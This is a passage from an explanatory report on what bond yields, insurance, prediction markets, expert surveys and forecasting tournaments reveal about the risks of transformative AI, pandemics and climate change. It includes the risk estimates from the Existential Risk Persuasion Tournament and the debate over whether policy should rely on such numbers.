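The Ramsey rule above assumes that growth is certain. Uncertainty makes people save more, as a precaution. If growth follows a bell curve with variance V, the rule becomes

r = ρ + h + ηg − ½η²V

Suppose AI raises expected growth by one percentage point but also raises the standard deviation of growth from almost zero to ten points. At η = 2, the higher growth adds two points to the real interest rate and the uncertainty subtracts two, so the rate stays the same.

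Faster growth may also leave people valuing extra money as much as before. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth meant a thousand more pairs of shoes for each person, extra money would soon be worth little to them. If it meant a drug that added twenty years to life and went on sale in 2045, people might save hard to afford it. Chow and colleagues cite work by Trammell showing that new goods can keep the value of extra money high however rich people become. The same can happen if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, though neither exception applies to extinction.

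The risk of recoverable disasters pushes interest rates down. In 2006 the economist Robert Barro used the risk of rare disasters, such as wars and depressions, to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. Investors accept a low return on a bond that still pays after a disaster, because it provides money when people have least. The bond has no such advantage in an extinction, because nobody is left to collect.

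Suppose η is 2 and consumption is constant except for a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption. After the disaster, an extra unit of consumption would be worth four times as much. A safe unit next year therefore has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4, or 1.03, and the real interest rate is about three points lower than it would be without the risk. If the disaster were extinction instead, the unit would be worth nothing afterward, so its expected value would be 0.99 and the rate would be about one point higher than without the risk.

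The two effects can cancel. Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, and three-quarters of that risk is extinction and one-quarter is a halving of consumption. The expected value is 0.99 + 0.0025 × 4 = 1, so the interest rate would be the same as if there were no danger, even though the chance of catastrophe over thirty years would be 26%.

Most pandemics and most climate damage would leave survivors who still wanted money, so fear of them should lower safe interest rates. An extreme pandemic or a hostile AI might leave no survivors, and fear of that should raise rates. An investor who worried about both kinds of outcome would therefore push rates in both directions.

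### Bond yields around AI releases

Too many things affect the level of interest rates to isolate one cause, but changes around particular dates may be more informative. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. In the July 2026 version of their paper, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The falls often began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

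To check whether chance could explain this, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times, each time using 30 random dates with the same number in each year. After a correction for testing many maturities, random dates produced changes as extreme as those around the real releases about 4% of the time, measured from 15 trading days before to 15 after. With 30 days on either side, they did so 13% of the time. A second test with different assumptions gave 8% and 15% for the same two windows.

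They also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, including when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer, and in the shorter window chance alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

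GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but leaving out that date or any other single date made little difference to the result. The pattern also remained with controls for economic news and stock market volatility.

The evidence is respectable but limited. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025, and a typical trading day that year was within 30 trading days of about four releases. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects. This works only if the releases have similar effects and those effects add up. When they left out two or three well-chosen dates, the pattern for good news kept its direction but could lose statistical significance.

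*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines a related puzzle, why the US natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that economists expect once temporary shocks have passed. Some economists attribute the rise to AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has raised his own estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. The current chair, Kevin Warsh, by contrast, thinks AI will hold down prices and so allow lower rates.

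Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate during three-day windows around AI releases. The estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and central bank meetings explained none of it. The declines around AI releases support the finding that yields fall around releases, but this evidence is only partly independent because it uses similar dates and the same bond market. The declines also make it hard to attribute the increase in real yields since 2022 to AI, unless investors learn about AI mainly on other days.

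### One fall in yields, several explanations

A fall in yields after good news about AI is strange under the Ramsey rule, because it implies that investors came to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extinction or a lower chance of a world so rich that money stops mattering. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question with "No", based on an earlier version of the study that covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi now read the same kind of movement as a sign that investors take transformative AI seriously, because otherwise a new chatbot should not move government bond yields.

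A change in the probability that money becomes worthless cannot by itself explain the movement in bond prices. If nothing else had changed, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity would have changed in price by the same proportion, since both would become worthless together. The ratio between their prices moved, so something else must have changed as well.

The estimated effects are also hard to believe. Under the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of extinction or limitless wealth by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these effects add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. The yearly probability would therefore have had to be at least 2.93% before ChatGPT appeared. In the model, either outcome becomes possible only after ten years, so a probability that high would have added about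 two points to the 30-year real yield, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call their model's assumptions implausible and consider several others.

AI could make the economy richer but many holders of safe bonds poorer. If the gains go to shareholders while workers lose wages, workers who expect hard times will save more and accept lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his summary.

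A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more of the automated labour. Households therefore compete for wealth in advance, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Both models are reasonable, and they differ in who gains from AI and how.

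Andrews and Farboodi describe another route, in which AI enriches people who already save a large share of their income, and their extra savings lower interest rates. They cite Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, as an example. In his model, however, optimism about AI first raises the real rate, as people pay for new equipment, and the rate is lower only once the economy has accumulated much more capital. The same good news can therefore raise or lower yields, depending on how far the investment boom has gone.

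Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that good news about AI improves the American government's finances. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi partly tested this using the price of insurance against a US default. That price showed no strong pattern around AI model releases, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

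Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but with so few releases the difference could also be chance.

None of these explanations easily accounts for why yields did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not very bad. Around those 13 releases, Metaculus forecasters still raised the probability of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 around the other releases.

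Investment spending gives a different impression. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred expectations from technology companies' huge investments and from industry forecasts. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the spending implies that companies expect high but very uncertain economic growth.

A fall in yields after an AI release could therefore reflect lower expected growth, higher expected growth that workers do not share, a savings boom, safer government debt or less fear of extinction. To choose between these explanations, an analyst needs evidence besides yields about who gained, who saved and what they believed.

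### Why share prices are harder to read

Chow and colleagues give several reasons to be careful when inferring investors' expectations about AI from the share prices of AI companies. Shares gain value in a profitable AI boom but become worthless if humanity goes extinct, so investors' hopes and fears offset each other in the price. The developer that succeeds may not be publicly traded, as OpenAI is not, and a government might seize its profits.

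Higher growth may also lower share prices in general. If dividends grow at a rate g, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by r − g. Using the Ramsey rule without extinction risk, r − g equals ρ + (η − 1)g. With ρ at 1% and η at 2, shares are worth 50 times next year's dividend if growth is 1%, and only 33 times if it is 2%. The faster growth raises future profits, but it raises the interest rate even more. If η is below 1, the result is reversed. (The 2023 paper states this condition the wrong way round in one sentence, though its example is right.)

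Andrews and Farboodi found that the main American share index and the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI developers, mostly moved around good and bad AI model releases as they did around random dates. A high Nvidia share price shows that investors expect the company to sell many chips. The price would be high whether they expected AI to be useful or transformative, and it gives no information about the risk of extinction.

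### Betting before the event

Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect transformative AI can profit before any catastrophe, even though no one can collect on a bet that the world will end. If other investors eventually notice the danger, long-term interest rates will rise and bond prices will fall while there is still time to spend the money, so anyone who bets against bonds now would gain.

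The potential gains are large. In early 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of American government debt, and each percentage-point rise in rates would have reduced its value by about 4%. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in rates on bonds with more than ten years to run would cost bondholders over $1 trillion. By their approximation, the same rise would reduce the value of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by 60%. An exact calculation for a single payment due in 20 years gives a loss of about 44%.

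Investors sometimes discover hidden facts. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence that markets can anticipate transformative AI. Some people already knew what the bombs contained, and investors were proved right within months, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

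A bet against bonds can fail even if the belief behind it is correct. If a fund manager expects a disruption in fifteen years but rates fall for the first three, the bet loses money and her clients may withdraw before she is proved right. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. She also needs other investors to change their minds before the event. Chow and colleagues point out that an investor who refuses the bet on these grounds has to believe both that disaster will come very suddenly and that other investors will not see it coming. That is a fair reply for AI, since there has been plenty of public warning, but it is less convincing for an engineered pandemic, which a small group could prepare in secret.

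Believers can instead borrow at today's rates and spend the money. This works even if no one else changes their mind. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year. If she can borrow $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average. She would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%.

Borrowing works less well for people with moderate beliefs, because most people pay more interest than governments do. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years gains 0.35 percentage points a year by borrowing, so she loses if she pays two points more than the government. At that higher rate, she would need to see a 45% chance before a 30-year loan was worthwhile, assuming she would otherwise have been content with the government's rate. Lenders would also want security or proof of income, which limits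 how much she could borrow.

The reply refutes the claim that extinction risk cannot affect prices. It gives much less reason to think that prices would reflect a 1% or even a 10% chance of extinction, because at those levels the reward for correcting the price is too small and comes too slowly.

A trader who took the advice in January 2023 would probably have made money by the end of 2025, because long-term real yields rose by about one percentage point. But yields fell in the days around AI releases, so the overall rise may have had causes other than AI.

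### House prices, pandemic bonds and insurance

The evidence on climate change is more direct, because some of its damage falls on things people buy and sell. Asaf Bernstein, Matthew Gustafson and Ryan Lewis found in 2019 that American homes exposed to rising seas sold for about 7% less than similar homes at the same distance from the beach. Justin Murfin and Matthew Spiegel, using different data, found no clear discount. Even if the 7% figure is right, it reflects the sea-level rise buyers expect, not the collapse of an ice sheet. A buyer who plans to sell in ten years also cares mostly about what the next buyer will believe about the risk.

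In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. The bonds paid high interest, but investors would lose some or all of their money if a severe enough outbreak occurred, and that money would go to poor countries. The riskier bonds, which covered coronaviruses, paid about 11 percentage points a year above the benchmark rate.

Part of that 11 points compensated investors for taking a risk that might hit them when their other investments were also falling, so it is not an estimate of the yearly chance of a pandemic. The payout also depended on detailed rules about the number of deaths, how fast they were rising and how many countries they had reached. An Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering a payout, because too few of the deaths were in a second country. COVID-19 triggered a payout of about $196 million in April 2020.

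Investors in such a bond cannot lose more than they put in, so a pandemic that killed a million people would cost them the same as one that killed a billion. The price therefore reflects how likely an outbreak is to pass the threshold, not how much worse it could get. For a fat-tailed risk like pandemics, most of the expected harm lies beyond the threshold.

Insurers can pay for many separate house fires, but not for a disaster that strikes all their customers together, so they usually cap such losses or exclude them, as they do with nuclear war. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI.

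An exclusion shows that an insurer does not want to cover a loss at a price customers would pay. The insurer may think the loss is likely, or it may have no past claims to estimate it from, which is Knightian uncertainty in practice. These exclusions mostly concern ordinary lawsuits, such as those over a chatbot's bad advice. They are not evidence for or against an AI catastrophe, which no insurer could pay for.

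### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, traders put the probability at roughly 30%. Prediction markets work well for elections, which happen often and are decided soon.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe kills a billion people by 2050, and it sells for 3 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is close to zero can bet against it, but she has to set aside 97 cents until 2050 to earn 3. That is a return of about 0.13% a year, far less than a government bond would earn her, so she won't make the bet unless the market pays interest on her deposit. A price of 3 cents may therefore mean that traders put the chance at 3%, or that they put it at 0.1% and don't find it worthwhile to correct the price.

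The price can also be too low, because someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10% may doubt that she would survive to collect, or that the company running the market would survive to pay her. But a dollar would be worth more to traders after a recoverable catastrophe than it is today, which pushes the price up.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested avoiding the payment problem by trading tickets to a refuge, which would be valuable in the disasters that make money useless. Chow and colleagues would like to see large real-money markets in long-run economic growth. They contrast these with Metaculus and play-money sites, where no one can earn a fortune by correcting a mistake. A market in growth could show whether investors expect a boom, but people who expect extinction would still have little reason to trade in it.

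## Surveys and forecasting tournaments: what experts and forecasters expect

Researchers can't infer a 1% chance of catastrophe from bond yields, and no market pays out after human extinction, so they ask people what they expect instead. They have surveyed economists, AI specialists, biologists, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions). Surveys can cover events that nobody could bet on, but respondents lose little if they are wrong.

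### Capable AI and ordinary growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work and can run a company as well as a very good chief executive. An ability counted only if AI could do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a professional.

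On average, economists gave the slow-progress scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Although moderate and rapid progress together received 61.4%, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Median growth forecast, five years to 2050 | The same if progress is rapid (median 10th and 90th percentiles) |
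|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) |

These forecasts are less conservative than they look. The two long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth around 2050 at 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' forecasts for rapid progress also imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecasts do. Still, 3.5% is below the average for 1951 to 1973, and no group's median came near the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues assumed for transformative AI.

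Many economists explained the gap by pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

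Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary growth until 2030, but a weaker reason to expect 3.5% growth two decades after machines have overtaken people at most kinds of work. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part in the survey objects that past technologies spread slowly because existing firms had to reorganize around them, whereas AI this capable could start and staff new firms. He expected growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050 and thinks many of the survey's forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten.

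His number depends on robots building robots without running short of something else, while the economists' numbers depend on such a shortage lasting for decades. We can't tell from the survey which is right. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey showed a graph of it next to the question.

The sample is another reason for caution, because only about 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists. Bayesian Investor suspects that AI company staff who expect the most from AI were the least willing to take the time, though nobody has data on the people who declined. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those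 they had invited, which lowered the 2050 forecast under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts. If G is growth and S is the scenario, then

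Var(G) = E[Var(G|S)] + Var(E[G|S])

The first term is the spread of growth within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Each term then divides again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the differences between them. For this calculation, Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's forecasts and merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one. For growth to 2030, the four parts are:

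| | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Differences between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists' disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16.1%, and the rest of their disagreement for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and that their disagreement about how soon it will arrive adds very little to the variance.

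The calculation is correct, but the result follows largely from the economists' belief that rapid AI progress would add less than a percentage point to growth by 2030. If they expect AI progress to hardly affect growth, their disagreement about that progress can hardly affect their growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% if progress is rapid, and about 2% otherwise. In that case, differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance. Cunningham could therefore still be right about a wider debate that includes people who expect explosive growth. The sample included few such people, and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% so that outliers would not dominate the variance.

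The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, which is also a problem for the 2050 forecasts. Bayesian Investor expected machines to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress before 2030 was moderate or rapid. One economist likewise expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in every scenario. Two people may both choose "rapid" even though one expects progress to stop in 2031 and the other expects it to continue. The calculation then treats their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics.

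### Catastrophe in a question about growth

All three scenarios describe what AI can do and leave out any harm it might cause. The survey had no question about extinction, but Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity would cease.

Some respondents included catastrophe in their growth forecasts. An economist who saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050 entered −100% as the 10th percentile and 20% growth as the best case. A superforecaster also entered −100% as the 10th percentile, reasoning that artificial general intelligence was more likely than not by 2050 and had a 40% chance of causing extinction. Together, those probabilities imply an extinction risk of at least 20%.

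These answers have almost no effect on the published results. Karger and colleagues took the median of everyone's 10th percentiles, which for economists was growth of 0.4% in the five years to 2050. The median would be the same if the pessimists had entered −1% instead of −100%. Averaging has the opposite fault, because one person can determine the result. If one superforecaster out of 38 puts the risk at 20% and all the others put it at zero, the average is about 0.5%.

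Smaller risks can disappear even from an individual's answers, because the survey asked only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as long as humanity survives. Her 10th percentile is then 0.6%. If she also sees a 5% chance of extinction, her 10th percentile falls to 0.1% and her median to 2.4%, which a reader would attribute to slight worry about a recession.

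The choice of years also matters. If a war or pandemic in 2035 halved output, rapid rebuilding might follow, and growth between 2045 and 2050 would then look excellent.

Medians also conceal large upside risks. Suppose someone accepts the economists' scenario probabilities and expects growth of 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.8% if it is moderate and 30% if it is rapid. Her average forecast is 6.3%, but her median is below 3% because she gives rapid progress only a 14% chance. A forecaster can therefore take transformative AI seriously and still have a median near trend. In this survey, however, the economists also forecast growth under rapid progress, and most did not expect it to be explosive even then.

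### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the economists' survey, had asked directly about catastrophe in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October and included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement would produce good estimates that both groups accepted.

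Participants in the tournament first worked alone, then in separate teams of experts and forecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Since nobody could score a forecast for 2100, the organizers also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast. This encourages careful thought, but it rewards people for knowing what others believe, even if those beliefs are wrong.

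The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The overall medians come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the other rows come from the tournament's results for individual risks.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
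| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The organizers asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey because they worried that a public debate might spread dangerous ideas. Respondents therefore gave those answers after less discussion.

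Climate change has no row because the tournament produced no comparable median for a climate catastrophe, though participants did answer other questions about climate, such as future temperatures. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 8%, one point less than their median for all catastrophes. That one-point difference is not an estimate for climate, because medians for separate causes don't generally sum to the median for all causes, and one catastrophe can have several causes.

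The groups differed most over AI, and the gap was proportionally widest for the near future. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and experts put it at 0.35%, 35 times as high. For a catastrophe by 2100, the experts' figure was less than six times the superforecasters'.

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported that experts and superforecasters converged only minimally after months of argument, and called this puzzling because they had an incentive to persuade each other. Each group had a defensible reason not to defer to the other. The experts could say that superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-run political questions. The superforecasters could reply that people who already feared AI were more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. These arguments explain why each group thought it could discount the other, but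 they don't give a better estimate of the risk.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Participants also answered questions that would resolve within a few years. The organizers checked the first of these to resolve in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, partly to learn whether people who were right about the near future had distinctive views about extinction.

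The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Participants overestimated how quickly some climate technologies would spread, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

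Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had little relation to their estimates of extinction risk, so their track record does little to show which group to believe. The result is also weak evidence about who is right on AI risk, because it rests on only a few dozen questions, several of them about closely related AI tests.

AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected, which is evidence against some of the lower risk estimates. A superforecaster who gave a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance because she thought powerful AI was decades away should now raise that number. Her forecast for 2100 may need less revision, because powerful AI had plenty of time to arrive by then even on her original timeline. If a forecaster's estimate was low because he was confident that people would control AI, its performance in a mathematics competition gives him little reason to change it.

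In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the latest benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. This makes the 14% chance that economists gave to rapid progress look more likely to be too low than too high, although benchmarks are much narrower tests than running a company or fixing the plumbing. The results are not direct evidence of how capable AI would affect growth or human survival.

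### Forecasts of AI-enabled pandemics

In a July 2025 study of AI progress and biorisk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if a language model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those rates amount to about a 3% and a 14% chance of at least one such pandemic.

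Most participants had expected AI to pass that test only after 2030. Further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, before the study came out. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already 1.5%.

That reading is probably too literal. People who imagined the test result after 2030 may also have imagined other technology of the 2030s, such as cheaper DNA synthesis and better laboratory robots. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, language models gave novices no clear advantage at the core laboratory tasks, which is another reason to doubt that a written test score alone raises the risk fivefold.

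The experts also expected safeguards to reduce the risk. Their median estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% when they assumed compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong protections on AI models. The ratio of the two estimates may be more useful than either one alone, since an error that scales both by the same factor cancels out. But the ratio still depends on the experts' view of how well screening would stop a determined attacker, which nobody has tested.

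### Why a track record says little about a 1% risk

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose two forecasters answer many independent questions, each about an event whose true chance is 1%. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%.

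If an event doesn't happen, the first forecaster scores 0.01² = 0.0001 and the second scores 0.001² = 0.000001. The second, who is wrong, does better by 0.000099. If an event happens, they score 0.9801 and 0.998001, and the second does worse by 0.017901. Her average disadvantage per question is

0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081

Luck can easily hide such a small gap. The difference between the two scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of

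0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00179

After n questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.00179/√n. The expected gap equals two standard errors when √n is 2 × 0.00179/0.000081, or about 44, which takes roughly 2,000 questions. By the same method, 25 questions are enough to distinguish a forecast of 90% from one of 50% when the true chance is 50%.

If a tournament asks about a hundred independent events that each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. A forecaster who said 0.1% for each would then score better than one who correctly said 1%.

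The Brier score is poor at telling small probabilities apart, and counting events works better. Among 500 questions with a true chance of 1%, about five events should happen. If the chance were 0.1%, three or more would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so three events would be good evidence against the lower forecast. But nobody has anywhere near 500 independent questions about catastrophes. If the true risk of extinction from AI were the experts' 3%, it would take about 680 comparable questions to tell that forecast from the superforecasters' 0.38% by Brier score, and there is only one.

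Superforecasters' accuracy on geopolitical questions persists from year to year, so their skill is real. Extrapolating from that record to extinction risk assumes, perhaps correctly, that someone who can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in next year's elections can also tell 0.4% from 3% for an event with no precedent.

### The form of the question

People's estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the tournament's organizers asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, and the median answer was a few per cent. When they asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed some familiar rare events for comparison, the median fell to less than one in a million.

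The beliefs of two randomly chosen groups can't differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Many people probably had no number in mind and used "5%" to mean "unlikely". The odds format makes tiny probabilities easier to express, but its examples may also lower people's answers, since someone who has just read about lightning strikes may feel that extinction should be rarer. The experiment doesn't show which format comes closer to what people believe. Trained forecasters may be less affected because they often use small probabilities.

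The wording of a question can change experts' estimates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked random subsets of them different versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% for such an outcome from future advances in AI in general, and 10% for one caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Naming the cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

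The difference between 5% and 10% matters less than the difference between 5% and one in a million. Published surveys of ordinary people are therefore close to useless as estimates of extinction risk. Surveys of AI researchers are better evidence that many of them take the danger seriously than of its exact size.

### Whether policy should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They described two ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it: counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, or calculating from an accepted theory, as an astronomer does when using the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which in Narayanan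 and Kapoor's view is no more reliable when expressed as a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor supported this by pointing out that the tournament's participants failed to converge and that forecasts of rare events are hard to score. They also made the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom or spends their money should be able to give reasons those people could accept, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They did not claim that the risk is zero. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

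Defenders of these estimates reply that a government's decision implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. Suppose a safety programme would cost $1 million and would certainly prevent a possible loss of $1 billion. Rejecting it makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 0.1%. A minister who rejects it because the probability is unknown has acted as if the chance were below 0.1%, and has hidden that assumption from anyone who might challenge it.

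The reply is right about the choice, but it doesn't improve the published estimates. It also overstates what a decision reveals, because the minister's decision is compatible with many combinations of probability, effectiveness and value. She may doubt that the programme would work, or may value the loss at 200 units, which would make the threshold 0.5%. As with Jones's model of safety spending, she only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

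How much the dispute matters therefore depends on the policy. Requiring AI companies to report serious accidents would impose little burden and would be useful even if extinction were impossible, so Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works well there. Halting the development of advanced AI for a decade would give up large benefits, and no version of that policy makes sense across the whole range of estimates. A government considering a halt would have to decide how likely extinction is, and it should give the public both its estimate and its reasons.

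## Comparing the three risks: how likely, and how sure, before acting

Governments have to divide limited money and attention among limiting warming, restraining AI and preventing pandemics. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of such dangers, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out at the research organization RAND. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gives probabilities only where they thought the evidence allowed. They put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%, but gave no figure for an AI catastrophe because they found little data or rigorous modelling.

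In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with people's. He reconsidered these estimates four years later in *The Precipice Revisited*.

In the table, the confidence grades are rough judgements based on how much evidence exists and how far experts agree.

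| | Extreme climate change | Transformative AI | Biological catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant record | Partial: ancient warm periods and regional famines | None | Long for natural pandemics, none for engineered ones |
| Understanding of the mechanism | Good for warming, poor for social collapse | Poor, mostly theoretical argument | Good for natural spread, partial for engineered pathogens |
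| Published estimates | Under 1% for warming above 4°C (Willis and colleagues); 1 in 1,000 for existential catastrophe (Ord) | 0% to almost 100% for extinction | About 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 30 per century for extinction or existential catastrophe |
| Confidence | Medium for warming, low for collapse | Very low | Medium for natural pandemics, low for engineered ones |
| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries; societies might recover | Extinction or permanent loss of control would be final | Humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far; extinction would be final |
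| Time to learn before commitment | Decades, but each year's emissions add to the warming | Unknown, perhaps a few years | Decades for natural pandemics, perhaps weeks after an engineered release |

### How Ord revised his estimates

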